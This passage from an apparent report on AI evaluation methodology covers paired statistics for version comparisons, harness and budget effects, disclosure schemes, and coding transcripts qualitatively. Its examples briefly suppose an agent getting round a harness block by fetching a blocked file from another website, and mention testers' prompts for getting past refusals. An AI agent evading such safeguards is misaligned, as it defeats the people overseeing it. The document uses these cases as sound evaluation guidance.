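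A large gain between versions is much stronger evidence of improvement when people know how much the method can change scores on that benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the largest shift Epoch AI saw from changing the harness was 15 points. A rise of 60 points with an unknown harness would therefore be good evidence that the new version is better, though poor evidence that it is 60 points better. Gains on many different benchmarks add less evidence than one might expect, because evaluators tend to improve their harnesses and raise their budgets over time, so undeclared changes of method will often push scores in the same direction.

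### The uncertainty of a difference

If the method stayed the same, only the system and chance can explain a change in score, and statistics can separate the two. Suppose both versions answered the same 1,000 questions, and the old one got 830 right and the new one 870. The simple 95% intervals, 80.7% to 85.3% and 84.9% to 89.1%, overlap slightly, so many readers would conclude that the versions may be equally good.

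That conclusion is wrong, because each interval describes the uncertainty of one score. For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE(old)² + SE(new)²) = √(1.19² + 1.06²) = 1.59 points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a difference of 4 ± 3.1 points, or 0.9 to 7.1, which excludes zero. The two separate intervals would stop overlapping only at a gap of 1.96 × (1.19 + 1.06), or 4.4 points. This is a stricter test because it allows for large chance errors in both scores at once, in opposite directions. The difference is significant if two independent intervals don't overlap, but if they do, readers have to calculate the interval for the difference before they can conclude anything.

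The calculation can be improved further, because it treats the scores as if the versions had answered different questions. Both versions probably tended to miss the same questions, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores and changed the gap little. A paired analysis accounts for this by comparing the versions question by question.

Suppose the new version solved 60 questions that the old one failed, and failed 20 that the old one solved. On the other 920 questions, the versions agreed, and these cancel out. If *b* is 60, *c* is 20 and *n* is 1,000, the standard error of the difference is

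√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(80 − 1.6) / 1,000 = 0.89 points.

The difference is now 4 ± 1.7 points. Under McNemar's test, if the versions were equally good, each of the 80 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 would then occur about once in 100,000 times.

Readers who have only the totals can't do this calculation. Totals of 830 and 870 could come from anywhere between 40 disagreements (split 40 to 0) and 300 (split 170 to 130), so the margin could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.4 points. Evaluators can solve this by also publishing *b* and *c*. In the bug-repair example, these numbers (36 and 20) gave a paired interval whose lower end was just above zero, while an unpaired interval would have included zero, running from −0.9 to 8.9 points.

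With 83 and 87 correct answers out of 100, the percentages are the same but the evidence is far weaker. The unpaired difference is 4 ± 9.9 points. If the versions disagreed on eight questions, six to two, the paired difference is 4 ± 5.5, which still includes zero. This result is compatible with a gain of nine points, although people often report it as "no difference". To support a claim that two versions are equally good, evaluators have to state in advance the largest difference they would ignore and show that the whole interval lies within that margin. For a margin of two points, 1,000 questions with 80 disagreements split evenly would be enough, since the interval is 0 ± 1.75. With 100 questions and eight disagreements split evenly, the interval would be 0 ± 5.5, which is too wide.

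Runs with equal totals can also differ in which problems they solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one in OpenAI's web app and one in Epoch AI's own harness. The model solved six of 48 problems in each run, including two that it missed in the other.

Pairing removes the effect of question difficulty, but not the effect of a change in method. If the new version was also tested with a better harness, the harness could have produced the whole split of 60 to 20. The narrow interval would then make readers more confident in wrongly crediting the new version.

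### Four comparisons across a change of method

When ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, it declared the harness, reasoning effort and cost of each run, but gave no error bars. Both runs used the same weights, so the 37-point gap reflects only method and chance. The runs differed in reasoning effort as well as harness, with the maximum setting used for the 62.7% score and "high", two levels lower, for the 99.9%. The gap is 36 points when both harnesses use maximum effort and 45 points when both use high effort (54.8% and 99.9%).

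According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from a different harness, the Standard one. The Next Web made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. When both models use the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, so the valid comparison shows a gain of 55 points instead of the apparent 92. This is still an enormous improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The quotation omits the harness, which was the Provider Adapter according to ARC Prize's own post.

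In the second case, the weights and the harness may both stay the same while the questions change. The company Artificial Analysis combines the results of several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, and has revised the index repeatedly. On version 4.2, announced on 4 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 came first and Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On version 4.3, which followed within days, Astra led Sol by six points, 53 to 47, and tied with Fable for first place. The revision could have produced these differences without any change to either OpenAI model.

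Artificial Analysis lists what it changed in version 4.3. It adopted a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and replaced a banking test with one about automating business tasks. The new tests make up 15% of the index, so the swap can't have moved any model's score by more than 15 points. Astra leads by 19.2 points on the new Terminal-Bench, which has a weight of 10%, so that test accounts for 1.9 of the six points. Working out how much of the wider lead is due to the swap would also require the two models' scores on the removed tests. Scores can be compared only within one version of the index, and even then the announcements give no intervals to show how much of a difference could be due to chance.

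FrontierMath changed more drastically. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected edition after finding errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, of which 41 are private and used for the scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro on the old set, which is 19 of 48 problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the corrected set, or 36 of 41. Side by side, these scores suggest a gap of 48 points.

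The declared corrections allow a rough estimate of how much of this gap could be an artefact. Suppose that every fault made right answers count as wrong. GPT-5.5 Pro's 19 successes would then all be on problems that Epoch AI left unchanged, so the model would score at least 19 out of 41, or 46%, on the corrected set. If it also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would score 31 out of 41, or 76%. The corrections alone would account for between 7 and 36 of the 48 points. The remaining gap could be as small as five problems, which might be due to chance or to differences in how OpenAI and Epoch AI ran their tests. Epoch AI reports that models rank similarly on the two editions but score higher across the board on the corrected one. The size of a gap between a score on the old set and one on the new set is therefore unreliable, even though the order of the models is mostly the same.

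In the fourth case, only the statistical analysis behind METR's time horizons changed. Until 3 March 2026, METR penalized steep curves when fitting each model's curve, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

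A simplified example shows why one mistake affected models differently. Suppose that a typical task in the suite takes people 30 minutes, and that the data determine each model's success rate at that length fairly well. A strong model has log-odds of success of 2.4 at 30 minutes. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, they reach zero after four doublings, so the model's horizon, the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, is 8 hours. With a mistaken, shallower slope of 0.57, the horizon is 9.3 hours. A weak model with log-odds of −1.2 at 30 minutes has a horizon of 7.5 minutes with the correct slope and 7.0 minutes with the shallower one. The mistake therefore increases the ratio between the two horizons from 64 to 80, whereas an error that multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor would have left the ratio unchanged.

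METR disclosed the mistake and recalculated the time horizons from the results it already had. Horizons calculated after the fix can still be compared with each other, but comparing an old figure with a new one can suggest a change that never happened. For Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier estimate was about 14.5 hours, and the March post gives 11 hours and 59 minutes.

It is also easy to read too much into overlap between METR's intervals. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and the much later Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, and treats this as proof that METR's test fails to distinguish two obviously different models. But METR calculates each interval by resampling the tasks separately for each model, although the models attempted many of the same tasks. Using the same resamples for both models, fitting both curves to each one and calculating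 the ratio of the horizons would give a paired interval, which could well exclude a ratio of 1. The post may still be right that the data are too noisy for comparisons over a few months, but overlapping intervals don't establish that.

Results for individual tasks also show where a gap comes from. Removing the public tasks, which make up roughly 15% of the suite, lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, but changes most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. METR traced the drop almost entirely to a few machine-learning tasks, including one on which Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the successes are probably genuine because Opus 4.6 is good at such work. Even so, much of the measured difference between the two versions depends on whether the suite includes these few tasks.

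### Larger budgets and newer models

Evidence suggests that changing the token budget moves some versions' scores more than others, which is harder to handle than a uniform shift. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) in one harness on five benchmarks. Each model had ten attempts at every task, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a conversation grew too long, the model summarised it and continued.

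A model could also submit an answer, revise it and submit again, up to 999 times in one attempt. In half of the attempts, the harness reported whether each answer was right. In the other half, it reported only that the answer had been saved. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that published evaluations typically use and the study's budget.

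| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

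The size of the increase explains part of this pattern. TerminalBench evaluations already use large token budgets, and scores were still rising at 10 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues also examined earlier data on 71 hacking exercises, where all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Newer models usually outperformed older ones at large budgets. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues examined which tasks a model could solve in at least two separate attempts, how often it solved them, and how many tokens it needed. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking exercises, the gains were concentrated on hard tasks. Newer models also succeeded more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. They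 needed fewer tokens on four benchmarks, with no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

This may be because older models stop making progress before they use up their tokens, so a larger budget helps them little. Newer models can make progress on harder problems, which take longer, and a small budget stops them partway. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while the later ones generally kept improving. If this explanation is right, a test with a small budget would understate the newer version's ability more than the older one's, and make the progress between them look too small.

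The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. The main part of the study tests only six models, and the study uses only 12 FrontierMath problems, which newer models may have seen in training. Counting a problem as solved when any one of hundreds of answers is correct also inflates scores, especially when the harness gives the model feedback on which answers are wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Real users rarely have someone available who knows the answer and can give such feedback.

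Unlike longer attempts, extra attempts generally helped older models more than newer ones. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten independent attempts and counted a task as solved if any succeeded, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An evaluator can thus widen or narrow the gap between two versions by changing how the same number of tokens is split between attempts.

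Invented numbers show what this means for a comparison.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 30% | 33% |
| New version | 36% | 52% |

The new version scores 6 points higher than the old one with the small budget and 19 points higher with the large budget. Both figures are correct. If a developer tested the old version with the small budget and the new one with the large budget, the score would rise by 22 points. Readers can't correct for the budget by subtracting a fixed amount, because the larger budget adds 3 points to the old version's score and 16 to the new one's. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range and reporting how the score depends on the budget.

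### Equal settings or the best of each version

Even when two versions get the same budget, evaluators still have to decide whether to give them the same prompt and harness. With equal settings, any remaining difference must come from the versions or from chance, but the same prompt can be unfair to one version. If a team has spent a year adjusting its prompt to the old version's quirks, reusing that prompt will put the new version at a disadvantage. Some settings also have no equivalent across models. McFadyen and colleagues ran Anthropic's models at a reasoning effort called "xhigh" and OpenAI's at "high", and nobody can say whether these are the same amount of effort.

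The alternative is to look for the best set-up for each version. To measure time horizons, METR tries out each new model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a suitable harness, and fixes spurious failures before running the model on the separate tasks that count. OpenAI's preference for the settings of its own products rests on the same idea. This approach gives a better idea of what each version can do, but the result also depends on how hard the evaluators tried. If specialists spent a month on the new version and an afternoon on the old one, part of the gap between the scores comes from the extra work on the new version.

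Choosing the best set-up can also inflate a score. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and their scores vary independently with a standard error of 1.9 points. The highest score will be 2.9 points too high on average. The error is smaller when all the prompts are tested on the same questions, because their scores then rise and fall together, but it doesn't disappear. METR avoids it by choosing the harness on tasks that don't count towards the result.

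As with a single score, the right method depends on the decision. A company that wants to replace the model in an existing product should keep the prompt and tools the same, at least at first, because its customers will get the new model with that setup on the day of the switch. Anyone assessing the risk of misuse should compare the best performance each version can reach. Evaluators who can run both comparisons should report both, because the new version may do worse than the old one with the old prompt but better with its own, and neither result alone would reveal this.

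### Repairing a comparison

The simplest remedy is for evaluators to write down the method before testing the first version and keep to it. But a fixed test becomes outdated. Artificial Analysis held back changes to its index while several major models came out, then made two revisions in quick succession to keep the index useful. Among other changes, it dropped GPQA Diamond, on which leading models had become too good to tell apart.

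When the method has to change, evaluators can do a bridge run, in which they test the old version under the new method. This gives the missing quantity, S(old, 2). Suppose the old version scored 83% in the old harness and the new version scored 87% in the new one. If the old version scores 86% in the new harness, three points of the four-point gain came from the harness and one from the system. Epoch AI did something similar in November 2025, when it raised FrontierMath's token budget tenfold and reran a selection of recent, high-performing models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) likewise gives estimates for Opus 4.5 on both the old suite of 170 tasks and the new one of 228.

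A bridge run has its own sampling error, so a run on a few tasks can detect only large effects. If the two harnesses give different results on 14% of tasks, a bridge run on 100 tasks measures the effect of the harness to within about 7 points. With 400 tasks, the margin is nearly 4 points. If the developer has withdrawn the old version, evaluators who kept the old harness can instead run the new version under the old method. This measures the change in the system under the old method, which may differ from the change under the new one, as the budget example shows.

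Evaluators can compare models at matched budgets without a separate run for each budget. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score, so one long run also shows how many tasks the model had solved by any earlier point. The result may differ from that of a short run if the model knows its limit. In FrontierMath, for example, the prompt includes the model's token limit and when it will have to submit an answer, and a model with a lower limit might plan differently. Evaluators also have to say whether they matched tokens, money or time, because a higher effort setting can cost less money. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra cost about $41,000 at high effort and $26,000 at maximum effort.

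If only the grader has changed, evaluators can regrade the old outputs, provided they saved them. Without regrading, a change of grader may look like a drop in violations. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded answers from earlier runs. The other had an error in the problem statement. Regrading could not fix this because no model had seen the correct question, so Epoch AI reran the problem for every model that had scored more than 10% on Tier 4. Models below that threshold kept their old result on the problem, which could make their scores at most about two points too low.

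Sometimes none of this is possible, because the old version is gone, nobody saved the outputs, or the evaluators don't know what the earlier team did. They should then say that the scores are not comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a warning from 11 May 2026 that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that corrected scores would follow. Readers could therefore discount the old scores a month before the new ones appeared. For the bug-repair tasks, such a statement could read:

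> The new version solved 87% of the tasks. An earlier report gives 83% for the old version but does not state the harness or token budget. The evaluators cannot retest the old version because the developer has withdrawn it, so they cannot tell whether the new version is better. They have saved the new version's outputs and the harness so that they can test the next version in the same way.

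## What evaluators are asked to publish and what they publish

Several organisations have published lists of what an evaluation report should contain. The four compared here are all voluntary. They largely agree on what to disclose about a single score but offer much less guidance on comparing two versions of a system.

### Four voluntary schemes

NIST AI 800-2 is the draft guidance on automated tests that the Princeton researchers commented on. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period is over, but guidance that an international group published in July still linked to the draft. NIST's later *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22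 February on a draft about another type of test, which measures uplift, or how much an AI system adds to what its users could do without it.

The July guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the AAIMES Network). Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. They met in San Diego in December 2025, and *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists eight points of agreement. The members agreed, among other things, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. NIST, which hosted the meeting through its AI centre, called the agreement a preliminary consensus.

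In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). It is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, mainly of capabilities. It does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, or how to interpret results.

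The Canadian AI Safety Institute's post for the AAIMES Network proposes that evaluators of all kinds disclose at least the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The post describes itself as consistent with both the NIST draft and the Network's document, which builds on the NIST draft. Agreement among the three schemes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

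The fourth scheme comes from outside government. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that developers publish about their models. Most of its authors work at METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the research group GovAI or Stanford University, and they consulted 23 experts, including some from AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities.

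| | NIST draft | International Network | Canadian post | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurand | A clear objective and benchmarks that fit it | A precise definition of the construct, including what it leaves out | The purpose, the context of use, and the metric with its calculation | The capability and threat, the number and type of questions, and an example |
| Method | A section on running the tests | Model version, provider, settings, code version and full logs | Data set, procedure, model version, prompts and settings | Model version, active safeguards, elicitation and grader |
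| Uncertainty | A section on analysing and reporting results | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | Confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, and possible systematic errors | An uncertainty measure and the number of runs |
| Comparison of versions | Comparability as a principle of test design | The same grading for every version, and version numbers for the test | A check for overlapping intervals | No question about earlier versions |

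STREAM has the most demanding questions about conclusions. Developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would show their conclusion to be wrong, and how long they had to interpret the results before release. These criteria are most useful when developers write them down before the test, because a developer that sets the danger threshold after seeing the score can always put it just above that score.

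McCaslin and colleagues also give an example of why evaluators need to describe what a test measures even when it has a familiar name. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, into open-ended questions. OpenAI reasonably wanted to make the test harder and more realistic. But someone who guesses will get some multiple-choice questions right and hardly any open-ended ones, so scores on the two forms are not comparable.

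The International Network's only guidance on uncertainty is that results should come with a standard error or interval. An evaluator could comply without stating whether the interval covers the choice of questions, the randomness of the answers, or both. The Canadian post says its intervals apply to similar questions, and NIST covers the statistics in a separate report, AI 800-3.

The guidance is weakest on comparing versions of a system. The Canadian post suggests checking whether two models' intervals overlap, which can miss a real difference. The International Network recommends using the same scoring rules and graders for all versions, but lets prompts and settings differ if the aim is to find each version's best performance. It also recommends numbering versions of the test, so that a change from version 1 to version 2 signals a significant redesign, but its document doesn't include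 a step for running the old system on the redesigned test. A developer could answer every question in STREAM's checklist and still leave readers unable to tell whether its new model is more dangerous than the last one.

One of the Network's recommendations makes small improvements harder to detect. The Network suggests using 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and the other 20–30% for the reported result, so that evaluators don't tune prompts to the questions they report on. In the bug-repair example, the new version's gain of four points on 400 tasks had a 95% interval from 0.4 to 7.6 points. If the evaluators had kept 100 of those tasks for the final test, the interval would have run from about −3 to 11 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large collection of items needs a smaller share for tuning.

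### What the public record contains

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the necessary information is available for published results. It covered 101,955 results (101,843 according to the abstract) for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results came from leaderboards, common evaluation software and direct contributions, with 30 organisations contributing in all.

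The software first puts each result in its own row and matches different names for the same model or benchmark. It then works out what each score refers to. For example, it identifies the score in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" as accuracy, reported by Artificial Analysis, on the advanced part of MATH-500, one of several benchmarks in the MATH family. Next, it adds a benchmark description that a language model compiled from papers and online repositories. Finally, it checks which fields in the record are empty.

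Reuel and colleagues test whether an outsider could repeat a run by looking for the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model may produce. For agents, they also look for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. They flag a result if any of these fields is empty.

| Missing information | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one field needed to repeat the run | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
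| Maximum number of tokens | 95.6% of the same combinations |
| Temperature | 93.9% of the same combinations |
| Evaluation plan and limits | 100% of the combinations for agent benchmarks |
| A report from a second party | 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside evaluator reported results. On average, the outside evaluators' records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in, and the developers' records had 0.0%.

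These rates describe the records the software collected, which may lack details the developer published elsewhere. If a developer gives the token limit in a long PDF and a leaderboard copies only the score, the leaderboard's record has an empty field. Users also can't set the temperature of many reasoning models, so an empty field may mean there was nothing to report. For both reasons, the 96.5% overestimates what evaluators never disclosed. But the check is lenient, because a record can pass without the random seed, the hardware or, outside agent benchmarks, the harness.

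The figures for benchmark descriptions need more caution, because they measure the coverage of the project's own database as well as the quality of the documentation. Reuel and colleagues list 28 fields that a well-documented benchmark should have, such as goals, intended uses and known limitations. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, equivalent to three complete fields. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description for the software to use. For the rest, the fields that depend on this description were bound to be empty, even if the benchmark was well documented. The field for whether a benchmark is still maintained was empty for all 635, but it is new and relies on voluntary entries.

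Reuel and colleagues also looked for conflicting scores. Among the pairs with reports from several parties, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than 5%. Among only the 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric, the share was 51.9%. Differences this large can arise by chance. If a system has an 83% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs with identical settings would differ by more than five points about 30% of the time. Some of the conflicts therefore probably come from small tests rather than from different methods, but nobody can say how many without the settings and the number of questions.

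The lack of second reports matters most where readers depend on developers for results. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Agent results also always lacked the evaluation plan and limits, and the Network's July document leaves agent evaluations to other guides.

### Withholding details

Full disclosure can do harm, which is the main objection to these schemes. The Canadian post for the AAIMES Network lists three things that evaluators may need to withhold:

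- data sets with dangerous content, such as questions and answers about making weapons;
- methods that got a model to break its rules, because attackers could copy them;
- test questions that developers might train on, deliberately or by accident.

The post suggests different levels of detail for different audiences. The public should get enough detail to understand the result but not enough to misuse it. Governments and independent oversight bodies can see more under suitable controls, and developers may need the full details of any weaknesses to fix them.

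These levels can't simply be ranked from less to more access, because a developer needs to know which prompts got past its safeguards but should not see the questions that will test its next model. A government institute can see both. NIST has set up a testing programme on this principle. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, outside experts submit data sets and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests and tells the developers how their models did, while keeping the data out of training.

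Withholding questions can also help detect contamination. The Canadian post recommends publishing only part of a benchmark and comparing scores on the public and private parts. If the two parts are equally difficult, a much higher score on the public part suggests contamination. The post adds that evaluators may have to withhold a large share of the questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training data.

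Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding details, and the Canadian post does not list them. A developer may not want competitors to see how its harness works, but it can still state the number of attempts, the token budget, and whether both versions used the same harness. An outside body can check more sensitive details in confidence. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that NIST's AI centre is working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential.

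STREAM uses such outside checks to deal with dangerous information. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body. An invented example shows how much a report can still tell its readers:

> The test has 200 questions about working with dangerous pathogens. The developer has withheld the questions, answers and prompts used to get past refusals, because they could help someone cause harm. A government institute has read all of this material and the logs of both runs. It confirms that the questions are relevant to the stated threat and that both versions were tested with the same questions, prompts, harness, token budget and grader. The old version answered 90 questions correctly (45%) and the new one 110 (55%). The new version solved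 32 questions that the old one failed, and failed 12 that the old one solved.

Readers can calculate from these counts that the gain is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 16 points if the questions are independent. If they trust the institute, they can also rule out that a change of method explains the gain. They can reasonably conclude that the new version is better at answering questions of this kind. But they can't repeat the test, judge for themselves how dangerous the knowledge is, or find a mistake that the institute missed.

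Because the report discloses that it left out the prompts, readers know which part of the argument they have to take on trust. If it had left them out without saying so, readers would not know whether the two versions had the same prompts, or whether anyone had tried to get past the refusals.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with NIST's centre, is an example of a test with withheld questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has 600 questions about work with both harmless and harmful uses, and that the best models answered about 67% correctly. If the questions are independent, the sampling interval is about 63% to 71%. Readers have to rely on Scale's account that experts selected the questions and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them.

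Developers can also use "withheld for safety" to hide embarrassing details. They should therefore state what kind of information they withheld, why, and who outside the company has seen it. If nobody outside has, readers should trust the claims that depend on it only as much as they trust the developer.

The outside body may not be fully independent either. Edwards reports that NIST's centre tests unreleased models under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, often with safeguards reduced or removed and sometimes in classified settings. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Such access lets testers see things that could not be published, but an institute that depends on a developer's cooperation may hesitate to criticise that developer. This is a good reason to include the conflict-of-interest statement that the Canadian post recommends, and to say whether the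 developer could change or block the institute's findings.

### Whether templates reward form-filling

A detailed template may produce reports that are complete but uninformative, even when nothing needs to be secret. The Canadian post warns that rigid templates could encourage gaming, and the Network's members did not agree in San Diego on how flexible templates should be. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not of the tests, so a report would meet the standard if it fully described a useless test.

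Some of STREAM's questions are also easy to satisfy. For one of them, a report only has to state whether anyone compared an automated grader with human graders or with other automated ones, so "We did not compare it" is a valid answer. Readers still learn from this answer that nobody has checked the grader and that its errors could be large. Disclosing the gap is better than omitting it, as long as readers don't treat the number of questions answered as a score for the evaluation.

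Reuel and colleagues try to avoid this by giving no grades, rankings or pass marks. Their software shows readers what is missing, for example with the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also fills in what it can from existing sources, because evaluators have not widely adopted earlier forms that they had to complete by hand. Automatic collection saves work but can introduce errors, as the missing benchmark descriptions show.

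Empty fields are currently a bigger problem than meaningless answers. More than nine in ten records lack a token limit, so a template that got evaluators to write one down would be an improvement. Meaningless answers could become the bigger problem if regulators or customers required completed templates, because companies would then have a reason to write as little as the form allows.

Templates are harder to game if they require facts that readers can use in a calculation or check against the logs. "We used robust statistical methods" could appear in any report. An equally short sentence could state how many questions each of two versions got right that the other got wrong, which would let readers calculate the uncertainty of the difference between the versions' scores. An outside body with access to the logs could also check the counts.

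## What makes qualitative evidence structured

Anyone with the test logs can check how many tasks an AI system solved. To find out why it failed the others or what it tried, someone usually has to read the transcripts and describe what happened or sort it into categories. This qualitative evidence can be nearly as careful as a measurement or no more reliable than hearsay, depending on how people produce it.

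Suppose that evaluators have 640 transcripts in which the harness blocked something an agent tried to do, such as downloading a file. They want to know whether the agent looked for a way round the block. No standard defines structured qualitative evidence for AI systems, but good practice in qualitative research and metrology suggests seven parts:

- The evaluators fix the question before they read the transcripts. Otherwise they can pick whichever question turns out to have the most striking answer.
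- A rule determines which cases they read, such as 100 transcripts drawn at random from the 640.
- Written criteria state what counts. Asking the user for permission might not count as a workaround, for example, while getting the file from another website would.
- At least two people apply the criteria without seeing each other's verdicts.
- Someone searches for cases that would contradict the finding.
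- Other people can inspect the record, including the transcripts, the criteria and each reader's verdicts.
- The evaluators state how confident they are in the finding, and why.

The right rule for choosing cases depends on the question. A random sample suits a question about what the agent usually does. To find the worst thing it does, evaluators would do better to read the transcripts that a keyword search flags as suspicious, but then they can't treat the share of workarounds in that set as typical.

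Evaluators who fix their criteria before reading the transcripts may miss behaviour that nobody expected. Qualitative researchers often avoid this problem by developing their categories while they read. Evaluators can do this too, if they develop the categories on some of the transcripts, write them down, and apply them unchanged to the rest.

An anecdote may have none of the seven parts and still be true. A genuine screenshot of the agent fetching a blocked file from another website shows that the agent did this once. But readers can't tell whether someone looked through five transcripts or five thousand to find it, or what the agent did in the others.

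Expert opinion usually rests on more than one case. A tester who has spent a week with the agent may write that it "generally respects restrictions", and may well be right. But unless the tester says which transcripts they read and what they would have counted as a violation, nobody else can repeat the work, and if another expert disagrees, readers can only decide whom to trust.

Attaching a number to a judgement doesn't make it structured. A rating of "3 out of 10 for evading restrictions" has no unit, and readers don't know what would have made it a 4. Numbers based on judgement are more useful when they have a defined meaning, as a Type B uncertainty does. Structured qualitative evidence can also include counts, such as "nine of 100 transcripts contain a workaround", though this count depends on people's decisions about what a workaround is.

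### Categories and doubt about them

How evaluators can use categories depends on whether the categories have an order. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, explain the difference with a scheme by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Nominal categories, such as blood groups, have no natural order. Ordinal categories, such as stages of cancer, have an order but no fixed distances between them. When evaluators classify an AI agent's failures, the causes are nominal categories, while low, medium and high severity are ordinal.

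The most common category can summarise both ordered and unordered data, but a median requires an order, and an average also requires equal distances between categories. If evaluators code low, medium and high severity as 1, 2 and 3, one low and one high incident have the same average as two medium ones. The average would be misleading if "low" means a rude reply and "high" means a deleted database.

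An unordered category is either right or wrong, never slightly wrong as a measured length can be, so a margin of error makes no sense for it. Bilson and colleagues propose stating a probability for every category instead. The table applies their two example sets of probabilities for six categories to invented causes of two failed runs.

| Possible cause of failure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tool | 50% | 50% |
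| Misread instruction | 10% | 46% |
| Token budget too small | 10% | 1% |
| Missing knowledge | 10% | 1% |
| Server error | 10% | 1% |
| Refusal | 10% | 1% |

A report that gave only the most likely cause would read "faulty tool, 50%" for both runs. In run B, however, the evaluators have nearly narrowed the cause down to two, and checking how the agent understood the instruction might settle the matter. One way to express this difference in a single number is the normalised entropy,

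*H* = −Σ *pₖ* log(*pₖ*) / log(*K*),

where *pₖ* is the probability of category *k* and *K* is the number of categories. It is 0 if one category is certain and 1 if all are equally likely. Run A has an entropy of 0.84 and run B 0.50.

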